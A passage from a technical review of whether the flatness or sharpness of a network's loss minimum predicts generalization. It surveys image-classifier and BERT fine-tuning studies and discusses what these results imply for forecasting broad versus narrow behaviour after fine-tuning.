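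*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes a similar trade-off, in which SGD minimizes the expected loss minus a temperature times the entropy of the weights. The temperature rises with the learning rate. If either account held for fine-tuning, a higher learning rate would shift outcomes towards whichever solution has more volume, which one could test.

Ahmed and colleagues' derivation makes the strong assumptions that every minimum has zero loss, that the Fisher matrix is invertible (which it never is in LoRA), and that the gradient noise has the same shape as that matrix, with a strength of exactly $\eta/B$. When they checked the noise in small image classifiers, its shape matched this last assumption well, but its strength did not.

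*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, by Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, reaches a different conclusion with its solvable model, a network of linear layers that learns from noisy labels. At a small learning rate, SGD approximately minimizes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E\,\|g_{\text{batch}}(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $g_{\text{batch}}$ is the gradient on one random batch. Among solutions with equal loss, it therefore settles where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch. Low fluctuation and low sharpness coincide if the labels are equally noisy in every output, but they can separate otherwise.

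For example, suppose a model has two outputs, with label noise of variance 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the average squared sensitivity of each output to the weights. The trace of the Hessian is about $s_1 + s_2$, while the fluctuation is $s_1 + 0.01\,s_2$. A solution with sensitivities (1, 50) has trace 51 and fluctuation 1.5, while one with (2, 2) has trace 4 and fluctuation 2.02. SGD is biased toward the first because its fluctuation is smaller, even though it is about thirteen times as sharp.

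In the solvable model, the final sharpness does not depend on where training starts, and sufficiently uneven label noise can make it arbitrarily high. Xu and colleagues found the same trend in small nonlinear networks, including transformers. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped, which links the sharpening to batch noise. They suggest that label noise in language is uneven in this way, because words such as "the" are easy to predict and nouns and verbs are not. If so, SGD on text would tend towards sharper solutions. The analysis covers only small learning rates, and they say that large ones might suppress the effect.

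The linear model is a counterexample to a general rule that SGD favours flat solutions, but it cannot show which of two different behaviours SGD would reach. All its lowest-loss settings produce the same outputs on the training inputs, and if those inputs span every direction, the settings compute the same function everywhere. They then differ only in how they factorize that function.

It also explains why a rise or fall in sharpness during fine-tuning is weak evidence of a preference for flat or sharp solutions. If training ends at the same sharpness from every starting point, sharpness will rise when the pretrained model starts below that level and fall when it starts above it.

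### Short runs stop far from equilibrium

Posteriors and long-run distributions describe a process that has had time to explore. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, give the most favourable account of the link between SGD and the posterior. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material and find that SGD's local steady state is a posterior reweighted by how accessible each region is. In their experiments, the weights spread faster than in ordinary diffusion at first and more slowly later, so SGD may never reach some regions that hold a large share of the posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) also distinguishes Bayesian inference, which concentrates on the most degenerate solutions, from the local search on a fixed sample that people use in practice.

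Fine-tuning runs are short even by these standards. One pass over 6,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 188 steps, and the DeepSeek-V3.1 run had 40. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent needs about $1/(\eta h)$ steps to settle along a direction with curvature $h$. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is 1,000 steps for a curvature of 1 and 100,000 for a curvature of 0.01, so 188 steps are enough only where the curvature exceeds about 5. The weights hardly move along the flat directions, which contribute most of the volume. Adam changes these figures by rescaling the steps, but rescaling doesn't produce a gradient where the loss has none.

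For some directions, more time would not help either. In the two toy models used earlier to compare PAC-Bayes bounds, the second weight adds harm outside medicine in the first model and cancels it in the second. It does not affect the medical loss, so it has no gradient on any medical example and receives no batch noise. Starting from $(0,0)$, SGD always ends at $(1,0)$, which is the narrow solution in the first model and the broad one in the second, so the outcome depends on how pretraining arranged the weights. A posterior with a standard normal prior on the second weight would instead put it above 0.5, nearer the opposite solution, 31% of the time. In each model, the narrow and broad solutions have the same loss and the same $\lambda$, so the free-energy formula without its constants does not favor either one.

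Real networks mix their directions more thoroughly, and volume may still influence which solution a run approaches first. Scherlis and Belrose think the strong hypothesis, that training samples from the posterior, is probably false. They find a weaker hypothesis reasonable, that volume governs which basin training reaches but not where it ends up within that basin. They also propose measuring the volume of the starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which corresponds almost exactly to the probability that training produces that behaviour. In LoRA fine-tuning the pretrained weights are fixed, so the only randomness is in the initial $A$, the order of the data and any dropout. Schreiber and Goldstein's repeated runs showed that this randomness can matter. But the way to estimate a behaviour's probability is to repeat the run with many seeds and count the outcomes, which doesn't require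 measuring flatness or volume.

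## Why flatness and generalization come apart

Even if fine-tuning tended towards flat solutions, this would help with prediction only if flat and sharp solutions behaved differently on new inputs. Most of the evidence that they do comes from image classifiers tested on new images from the same source as the training images. Flatness does not reliably predict performance even in that setting, and predicting how broadly fine-tuning generalizes is harder.

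### How flatness became credible

Practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches did worse on test data than those trained with small ones, although both fitted the training data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, looked for the cause in the shape of the loss. They trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Then they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss and recorded how far it was above the solution's own loss, as a percentage of one plus that loss.

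| Network and data | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% / 97.8% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% / 59.5% | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% / 77.3% | 28.6 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% / 87.3% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% / 46.5% | 29.9 / 259 |
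| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% / 57.8% | 12.8 / 422 |

(CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.)

The large-batch solutions were sharper and less accurate in all six cases, but larger increases in sharpness did not consistently come with larger losses of accuracy. Sharpness rose 167-fold on the digits while accuracy fell by 0.2 points, and it rose about 9-fold on the shallow CIFAR-100 network while accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Keskar and colleagues also tried to improve large-batch training with methods such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The gap in test accuracy shrank, but the solutions stayed relatively sharp.

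The next year, *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) offered another explanation for the accuracy gap, which was that training with large batches makes too few updates. If each batch holds a tenth of the data, one pass makes only ten updates, while batches of 256 from 50,000 images allow about 195. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), this shortage caused the gap, which disappeared once researchers adjusted the number of updates. The sharpness that Keskar and colleagues measured may therefore have been a by-product of how the models were trained rather than the cause of their lower accuracy.

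Comparing two batch sizes was too narrow a test, so Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger one in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. They trained every network until its loss reached the same threshold. They then tested how well each of more than 40 measures ranked the networks by generalization gap, the difference between training and test error.

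They scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A high $\tau$ can be misleading. In one of their calculations, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random scored 0.362. So they also computed $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting and averaged over groups and settings, which lowered the depth measure's score to 0.11.

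Sharpness measures, including some derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and one taken from a proven generalization bound ranked the networks nearly backwards. These results were the strongest evidence yet that flatness predicts generalization, because the study's design removed some of the accidental correlations that could have produced Keskar's result.

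### What an average hides

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to the averaging. They argued that a measure that explains generalization should work in every setting within its scope, so they judged each measure by its worst-case sign error. For two training configurations that differ in one setting, the sign error is how often the measure puts their runs in the wrong order. A perfect measure has a sign error of 0, and a coin flip has 0.5. A measure that is always right for nine pairs of configurations and always wrong for a tenth has an average sign error of 0.1 and a worst-case sign error of 1.

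They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Every measure failed completely under at least one change of setting, so none beat a coin flip in its worst case. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. None reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures were right in many of those comparisons. For changes of learning rate, measures based on weight norms did better than the rest.

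Judging a measure by its worst case is a severe standard, since almost any measure will fail somewhere given enough comparisons. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the result as a reason to find out where each measure fails, which seems the right use of it here too. Someone comparing two fine-tunes of one language model needs a measure that works for that comparison, and they can't tell whether one will from its good average over thousands of small image networks.

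They also give a simple example of how a measure can correlate with error without affecting it. Multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights by ten doesn't change its decisions, so its error stays the same, but a bound based on the size of the weights becomes ten times as large. The bound can still correlate with error across ordinary training runs, because the data and the training method determine how large the weights become.

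### Equally flat, with opposite results

Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection shows that a sharp solution can generalize well, but not that the flattest solutions can fail to generalize. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) prove this second claim for a small and quite ordinary network in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*.

Each input $x$ in the task is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the product of the first two, $y = x_1x_2$, which is XOR written with $\pm 1$. The other $d-2$ numbers don't affect the label. The network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units with biases and trains on squared error. A unit with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ outputs $\mathrm{relu}(w\cdot x + b)$, which is zero unless $w\cdot x + b$ is positive.

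For this task, the construction works as follows, with $r = (d+1)^{1/4}$.

1. **Build a network that memorizes.** Give each training input $x_i$ its own unit, $r\,\mathrm{relu}(x_i\cdot x - d + 1)$. On $x_i$ the product $x_i\cdot x$ equals $d$, so the unit outputs $r$. Any other input differs from $x_i$ in at least one place, which lowers the product to $d-2$ or less, and the unit outputs zero. Multiply the unit's output by $y_i/r$ and add up all the units. The network now gives the right answer on every training input and 0 on everything else.
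2. **Build a network that has learned the rule.** Use four units, one for each pair of signs $(s,t)$, with the form $r\,\mathrm{relu}(sx_1 + tx_2 - 1)$ and the outgoing weight $st/r$. Only the unit that matches the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is active, so the output is always $x_1x_2$.
3. **Compute the sharpness.** When a network fits all $n$ training examples exactly, the trace of the Hessian is $\frac2n\sum_i\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If one unit is active on $x_i$, with output $h$ and outgoing weight $v$, then $\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2 = v^2(d+1) + h^2$.
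4. **Find the minimum.** The fit requires $vh = \pm1$, so this sum is smallest when $h^2 = \sqrt{d+1}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{d+1}$. Sharing the work among several units can't reduce it further, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Both networks have exactly this value of $h$ on every training input, so both have the lowest possible trace, $4\sqrt{d+1}$.

With $d = 30$ and 100 training examples, both networks have zero training loss and a trace of about 22.3, but one is correct on all of the roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs and the other only on the 100 training examples. The top eigenvalue, which measures worst-case sharpness, is a worse guide than the trace, because the memorizing network is much flatter by this measure. That network uses a separate unit for each example, so its curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, at about 0.2 each. The generalizing network uses the same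 unit for about 25 examples, and their curvatures add up to roughly 3 in one direction.

Wen and colleagues then varied the architecture and trained the networks using SAM with one example per batch. Theory predicts that, under suitable conditions, this form of SAM tends toward solutions with a low trace.

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM's solution generalize? |
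|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases | no | no |
| Biases and simplified batch normalization | yes | yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalization | no | yes |

(Batch normalization rescales each unit by its typical output over the training set, and layer normalization rescales the whole layer's output on each input. The proof for batch normalization covers nearly flattest solutions and needs a specially structured training set.)

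Biases matter because they let a unit respond to only a small region of the input space. Without a bias, a unit is active on about half of all inputs, so it can't respond to only one example. In the network with biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay but generalized much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 passes through the data.

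The setting in the last row of the table also has a flattest solution that memorizes, but SAM found one that generalizes. Something other than the trace must have determined which one SAM reached, and Wen and colleagues do not know what. A flatness-based forecast of whether fine-tuning will reach a broad or a narrow solution could fail in the same way, even if both were the flattest solutions available.

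### The right measure depends on the answer

The earlier comparison of average-case and worst-case sharpness used a result from Andriushchenko and colleagues for diagonal linear networks, which predict $\langle x,\beta\rangle$ with coefficients $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. The derivation of that result shows why no single sharpness measure can be right for every problem.

Take the loss $\tfrac12\|X\beta - y\|^2$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and its columns all have length 1. At a solution that fits the data exactly, the curvature is $v_i^2$ along $u_i$ and $u_i^2$ along $v_i$. Now scale the perturbation of $u_i$ by $\sqrt{|u_i|/|v_i|}$ and that of $v_i$ by $\sqrt{|v_i|/|u_i|}$, so that rescaling the two weights against each other has no effect. This multiplies each curvature by the square of its scale:

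$$v_i^2\,\frac{|u_i|}{|v_i|} = |u_iv_i| = |\beta_i|, \qquad u_i^2\,\frac{|v_i|}{|u_i|} = |\beta_i|.$$

Half the trace is therefore $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, the L1 norm of the predictor. For the worst case, suppose also that the columns of $X$ are orthogonal. Each pair $(u_i, v_i)$ then has its own 2 × 2 block, with $|\beta_i|$ on the diagonal and $\beta_i$ off it. The block's eigenvalues are 0 and $2|\beta_i|$, so half the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix is $\max_i|\beta_i|$.

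Orthogonal columns are impossible when there are more coefficients than examples, which is exactly when several predictors fit the data. The conflict between the measures survives, though. Suppose there are two training examples, with inputs $(1, 0, 0.71)$ and $(0, 1, 0.71)$ and both targets equal to 1, where 0.71 stands for $1/\sqrt2$. The predictors $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1.41)$ both fit perfectly:

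| Predictor | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Prediction for the new input (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

If the true rule uses few inputs, average-case sharpness identifies the better predictor here, and if it uses many, worst-case sharpness does. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so choosing a measure means guessing whether the true rule uses few inputs or many. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a problem in which 90% of the 200 coefficients were zero. Average-case sharpness, the appropriate measure for this problem, had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss, and the two measures could rank the networks in opposite orders.

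Shoham and colleagues find a different reason to distrust the trace. In their preferred measure, a direction of curvature $h$ contributes $h/(h+\delta)$. With weight decay $\delta = 0.01$, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.990 and a direction of curvature 100 contributes 0.9999. Raising the curvature from 1 to 100 therefore multiplies the direction's contribution to the trace by a hundred but hardly changes the predicted gap between training and test loss. The predicted gap depends roughly on how many directions the data constrain, and hardly at all on how tightly the data constrain them.

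This result assumes plenty of data and a calibrated model, meaning one whose predicted probabilities match how often it is right. It also assumes that the model's errors and its uncertainty are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Shoham and colleagues add that when the goal is instead to estimate the true weights, the expected error of a calibrated model without weight decay is proportional to $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1})$, so greater sharpness means lower error.

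### The learning rate as a common cause

Sharpness and test error can also be correlated because the same training setting, most likely the learning rate, affects both. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ becomes unstable where the curvature, measured by the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, exceeds about $2/\eta$. That limit is about 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 at 0.01. Higher learning rates therefore tend to produce flatter solutions, whether or not those solutions generalize better.

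Adaptive sharpness has the same problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. They grouped the models by data augmentation and by whether training had blended pairs of images. Within each group, a higher learning rate was associated with lower adaptive sharpness.

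For the convolutional networks, sharpness correlated strongly with test error within a group, but across all groups the rank correlation was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups. Without logit normalization, their overall correlation was −0.68, so the flatter transformers tended to make more errors.

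A high learning rate often improves networks trained from random weights, but in fine-tuning it can damage pretrained features and raise error on out-of-distribution inputs, as it did in the experiments with the image model CLIP. Flatness tends to increase with the learning rate, so it is associated with better generalization in the first case and worse generalization in the second.

The confound also weakens the large comparisons. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that batch size, momentum and weight decay affect training noise in much the same way as the learning rate. A study that varies all of them may be testing one influence several times, so a measure that responds to training noise could appear to pass several independent tests.

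Testing for a link between flatness and emergent misalignment by fine-tuning at several learning rates has the same problem. A higher rate may both produce a flatter model and push it further from its original behaviour, so flatness and behavioural change would correlate even if flatness had no bearing on how broadly the model generalizes. A cleaner test would compare runs that differ only in their random seed. The runs in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw significant misalignment on one seed but not on the other would be good candidates.

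### Functions that need a sharp solution

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, by Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, proposes that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function, and that some functions worth learning are complex.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model must separate numbers below 1 from numbers above 1, using the score $wx + b$. If the two classes lie at 0.5 and 1.5, the weights $w = 8$ and $b = -8$ give scores of −4 and 4. If they lie at 0.95 and 1.05, the same scores require $w = 80$ and $b = -80$. A 1% error in $b$ shifts the scores by 0.08 in the first case and by 0.8 in the second. Both models classify perfectly, but the one whose classes are closer together needs more precise weights.

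Mason-Williams and colleagues found that tightening the boundary between classes in artificial classification tasks increased sharpness, even though the models still generalized perfectly. They then trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM. The regularized models were often sharper than the unregularized ones, by measures that layer rescaling does not affect, yet they made fewer test errors, had better-calibrated confidence and handled corrupted images better. In 240 runs on CIFAR-10, flatness correlated strongly with a small generalization gap among models trained without regularization, but not among models trained with augmentation and SAM.

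The weak point of the argument by Mason-Williams and colleagues is "function complexity", which they call an interpretive lens. In the artificial tasks, they control the decision boundary directly, so they can test whether complexity explains sharpness. For the image classifiers, they mostly infer complexity from the sharpness it is supposed to explain. Their observation that regularization can make models both sharper and better does not depend on that interpretation.

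If the view is right, it supports the earlier guess that a narrow medical solution might be sharper than a broad one, because the narrow solution contains an extra boundary between medical questions and everything else. But the boundary would raise the measured sharpness only if the measurement data included examples near the boundary, and a fine-tuning set of only medical questions may have none. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% harmless data, which put examples on both sides of the boundary, so a difference in sharpness would be easier to detect in their narrow model than in one that became narrow without such data.

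### Is flatness at least necessary?

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) defends a weaker claim, that good generalization requires flatness even if flatness does not guarantee it. The paper uses a measure called relative flatness, computed on the last layer. A low value means a flat solution.

Part of their evidence comes from grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later begins to generalize. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. The measure stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply around when generalization began. Neural collapse, the clustering of each class's internal features, began during memorization, so it was a poorer sign that generalization had started.

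To test for cause and effect, they changed the training objective to reward sharpness:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L - \lambda\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the relative-flatness measure. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way throughout reached about 60% accuracy on validation images, compared with about 78% at best. On ImageNet-100, a larger set of photographs, the figures were 38% and 43%. When they removed the extra term partway through, accuracy recovered, and on CIFAR-10 the measure fell from about 2,210 to 1.9. Two small language models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences behaved similarly.

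This experiment goes further than a correlation, but the networks may have done worse because they trained badly, with sharpness as only one symptom. Jiang and colleagues had warned that adding a measure to the objective can change the loss in complicated ways and make training harder, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their term conflicts with the ordinary loss. A network that still classifies 60% of images correctly among ten classes has also generalized considerably, so the experiment shows at most that flatness is necessary for the best results. Han and colleagues also note that encouraging extra flatness does not improve generalization much.

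Han and colleagues computed flatness with the upper bound that Opazo criticizes. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer can inflate this bound. Opazo used such shifts to make pairs of models that behaved identically but whose bounds differed by a factor of 100. After one training step that included the bound, the models' predictions diverged in all 45 pairs. In five image classifiers, the largest difference in a predicted probability within each pair was at least 0.99. Subtracting the mean row first prevented the divergence.

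The factor of 100 was deliberately extreme. In ordinary trained classifiers, Opazo found that the raw proxy was only 10 to 12% higher than the corrected one when measurements began, and weight decay brought the two closer. But an experiment that rewards a high proxy value also rewards growth in the component that has no effect on predictions, so some of the very large values it produces may not describe the model's behaviour at all.

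Longer runs supported only part of Han and colleagues' finding. On CIFAR-10, training with the raw proxy lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average, and accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the proxy and changed the optimizer settings as planned. The runs did not support the claim that sharpness delays generalization after memorization. Three of the five memorized the training set without falling the required ten points behind on test data, and the other two fell behind without memorizing. In a further test on modular arithmetic, Opazo held the proxy at about 100 times its normal value by changing only the component that doesn't affect predictions, and the networks began to generalize at exactly the same step as their controls. Opazo concludes that whether exact relative flatness is necessary for generalization remains unresolved.

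Even a proof that flatness is necessary for generalization would not help much in predicting how broadly a fine-tuned model generalizes. The theory behind relative flatness assumes that the training features are representative of the test data, and Han and colleagues state that a flat model without representative features does not generalize. Medical questions are not representative of questions about marriage or politics. The broad and narrow models both do well on new medical questions, so if flatness is necessary for that, both must be flat.

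### When the test images change

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, ran a comparison like Jiang's on inputs that differ from the training data. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted and perturbed versions of its test images. They computed all the measures on the original training data. In each of 26 sets of trained models, they used each measure to pick the model expected to have the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images. A score of 0 means the chosen model had the smallest gap in its set, and 1 means it had the largest.

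Two sharpness measures scored 0.132 and 0.144, and the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the input scored 0.135, all better than the 0.394 from choosing at random. This is evidence that sharpness can carry information about how models handle shifted inputs. But choosing the model with the highest accuracy on held-out, unaltered images scored 0.178, and the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. The comparison covers only models with a very low training loss, a restriction that Nakai and colleagues had not fixed in advance. And because the target is the gap between accuracy on the training images and on the altered ones, a model with low accuracy on both can rank well.

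The averages again hid failures. In one of the three network types, many measures ranked models that differed only in learning rate about as poorly as chance, or worse. They did much better when models differed in weight decay. Nakai and colleagues conclude that people should check a measure on the kind of comparison they plan to use it for.

They also limit their findings to these artificial image changes and do not extend them to transformers or shifts in meaning. That limit matters for fine-tuned language models. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the training labels determine the right answer on the altered image, and a more stable model is more likely to give it, but the bad medical advice does not determine how the model should answer a question about marriage.

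## Fine-tuned models that tie on loss

A more direct test is to fine-tune one language model many times on the same data, confirm that every run does about equally well on the training task, and compare the runs on a different kind of input. If the runs differ only in their random seed, the learning rate can't explain a link between flatness and behaviour. Researchers have done this with BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights. BERT is tiny by current standards, and in these experiments it labels text instead of writing it. But the experiments are still the closest test of whether sharpness can distinguish fine-tuned models that perform similarly on their own task.

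### A hundred runs from one starting point

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him." The runs started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes through the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

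On new MNLI pairs, the models' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic set for detecting models that use shortcuts. One shortcut that works well on MNLI is to assume that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", because the second sentence does not follow from the first.

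On HANS pairs that break this word-overlap shortcut, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The spread was wider still within some sentence types:

| Sentence type | Example pair (the second does not follow) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The judge thanked the banker. / The banker thanked the judge. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The artist near the lawyer saw the actors. / The actors saw the lawyer. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
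| Relative clause | The lawyers met the author who the judge paid. / The author met the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The actors saw the doctor and the artist. / The doctor saw the artist. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was helped by the tourist. / The student helped the tourist. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

(The example pairs imitate those in HANS.)

Every model scored at least 93% on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, so the low scores come from relying on the shortcut rather than from a general failure at the task. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, and that small random differences determine which one a run ends in.

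The match with the medical example is imperfect. McCoy and colleagues report equal accuracy, which does not guarantee equal loss. Their models also differ by degree in how much they use the shortcut, and even the best barely beats guessing overall. MNLI contains some pairs with heavy word overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first, so the fine-tuning data provide slight evidence against the shortcut, whereas a set of purely medical questions provides no evidence against harmful answers on other subjects.

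### Sharpness of the BERT models

In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues chose 50 of these models at random and measured their adaptive sharpness on 2,048 MNLI training examples. For worst-case sharpness, they searched for the most damaging change that kept each weight within a set limit, or radius, of its original value. They used three radii, from 0.05% to 0.2% of the weight's size. For average-case sharpness, they added random noise to each weight, again with three radii, from 10% to 40% of its size. They computed each version with and without logit normalization, for twelve measures in total. The table gives the range, over the three radii, of the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between sharpness and error. A positive value means that flatter models tended to make fewer errors.

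| Adaptive sharpness | MNLI | HANS, word overlap | HANS, subsequence | HANS, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, normalized | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 to −0.13 | −0.21 to −0.17 |
| Worst-case, not normalized | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.24 to −0.13 | −0.22 to −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.07 |
| Average-case, normalized | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.48 to −0.29 | −0.28 to −0.27 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| Average-case, not normalized | −0.34 to 0.04 | −0.58 to −0.16 | −0.39 to −0.09 | 0.05 to 0.16 |

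(The subsequence shortcut assumes that any unbroken run of words from a sentence follows from it. The constituent shortcut assumes the same of any complete grammatical unit.)

Andriushchenko and colleagues emphasize worst-case sharpness at the smallest radius most, where no correlation exceeded 0.04. They conclude that sharpness is not useful for distinguishing these models. That seems right for worst-case sharpness. With 50 models and no real relationship, $\tau$ would fall between about −0.19 and 0.19 95% of the time, and most of the worst-case values are in that range.

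The average-case results are harder to dismiss. A correlation of −0.58 is about six standard errors from zero, too far to be explained by chance even as the strongest of 48 comparisons. It means that in 79% of pairs of models, the flatter one made more errors on the word-overlap pairs. Average-case sharpness was therefore related to which strategy a model had learned, but in the opposite direction from what the flatness literature would suggest. The correlation weakened from −0.58 to −0.16 when the noise was doubled from 20% to 40% of each weight's size.

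### The same measures on image models

Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar reversal in CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures. They tested the original model and 71 versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On ordinary ImageNet test images, worst-case sharpness without normalization was only weakly correlated with error (0.02 to 0.20). On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find hard, the correlations were −0.45 to −0.58, so flatter models tended to have higher error. On ObjectNet, another shifted test set, they were −0.33 to −0.51. A few average-case variants of sharpness had positive correlations with error on shifted images, but none was above 0.26.

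The likely cause is again the learning rate, which varied between the CLIP runs. A low rate leaves a model sharper but preserves its pretrained features. The learning rate can't explain the −0.58 for BERT, because all those runs used the same one, and Andriushchenko and colleagues do not identify another cause.

They also tested 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet from scratch, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. At the smallest radius, average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.46 with test error when they normalized the logits and −0.55 when they did not, so a defensible choice of measure reversed the conclusion. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, sharpness often predicted errors on corrupted images less well than errors on clean ones, and the flattest transformers were never the best.

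### Different strategies, different basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied all 100 MNLI models but measured how they lie relative to one another in weight space. Take two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and walk along the straight line between them, measuring the loss on ordinary MNLI data. The barrier height is the most that the loss rises above a straight-line average of its values at the two ends:

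$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big].$$

This can miss a hump in the middle of the path if the two ends are higher still. The **convexity gap** is therefore the largest barrier height on any part of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{\theta,\theta'}\,\mathrm{BH}(\theta,\theta'),$$

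where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are any two points between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1.0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0. The barrier height between the ends is zero, because the loss never exceeds 1.0. But between the second and fourth points the loss climbs from 0.5 to 0.8, so the convexity gap is 0.3. The two low points lie in separate valleys, which the barrier height alone would not show.

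Juneja and colleagues computed the gap for every pair of models, using 512 examples and steps of one tenth along each line. They then grouped the models so that gaps were small within groups. The MNLI models split into a basin of 88 and a basin of 12. Models in the small basin relied heavily on word overlap and paid little attention to grammar. The researchers repeated the experiment with BERT models trained to recognize duplicate questions (QQP) and to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA):

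| Training task | Score on the same kind of data, main / other basin | Diagnostic set | Diagnostic score, main / other basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% / 83.9% | HANS, word overlap | 30.1% / 9.6% |
| QQP | 0.879 / 0.872 | Questions with reordered words | 0.436 / 0.424 |
| CoLA | 0.601 / 0.600 | Sentences from other linguistics papers | 0.537 / 0.576 |

(MNLI scores are accuracies, QQP scores are F1 and CoLA scores are a correlation coefficient. The other CoLA basin holds one model of 48.)

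On MNLI, a difference of half a point on ordinary data goes with a difference of 20 points on HANS. But a model's basin accounts for only about 29% of the variance in word-overlap accuracy, based on the means and standard deviations that Juneja and colleagues report. Most of the rest is within the large basin, where accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 points. A continuous measure of how close a model is to each group explains more of the variation. Its correlation with HANS accuracy had a magnitude of 0.65 when they used 256 examples per line, and was stronger with 512.

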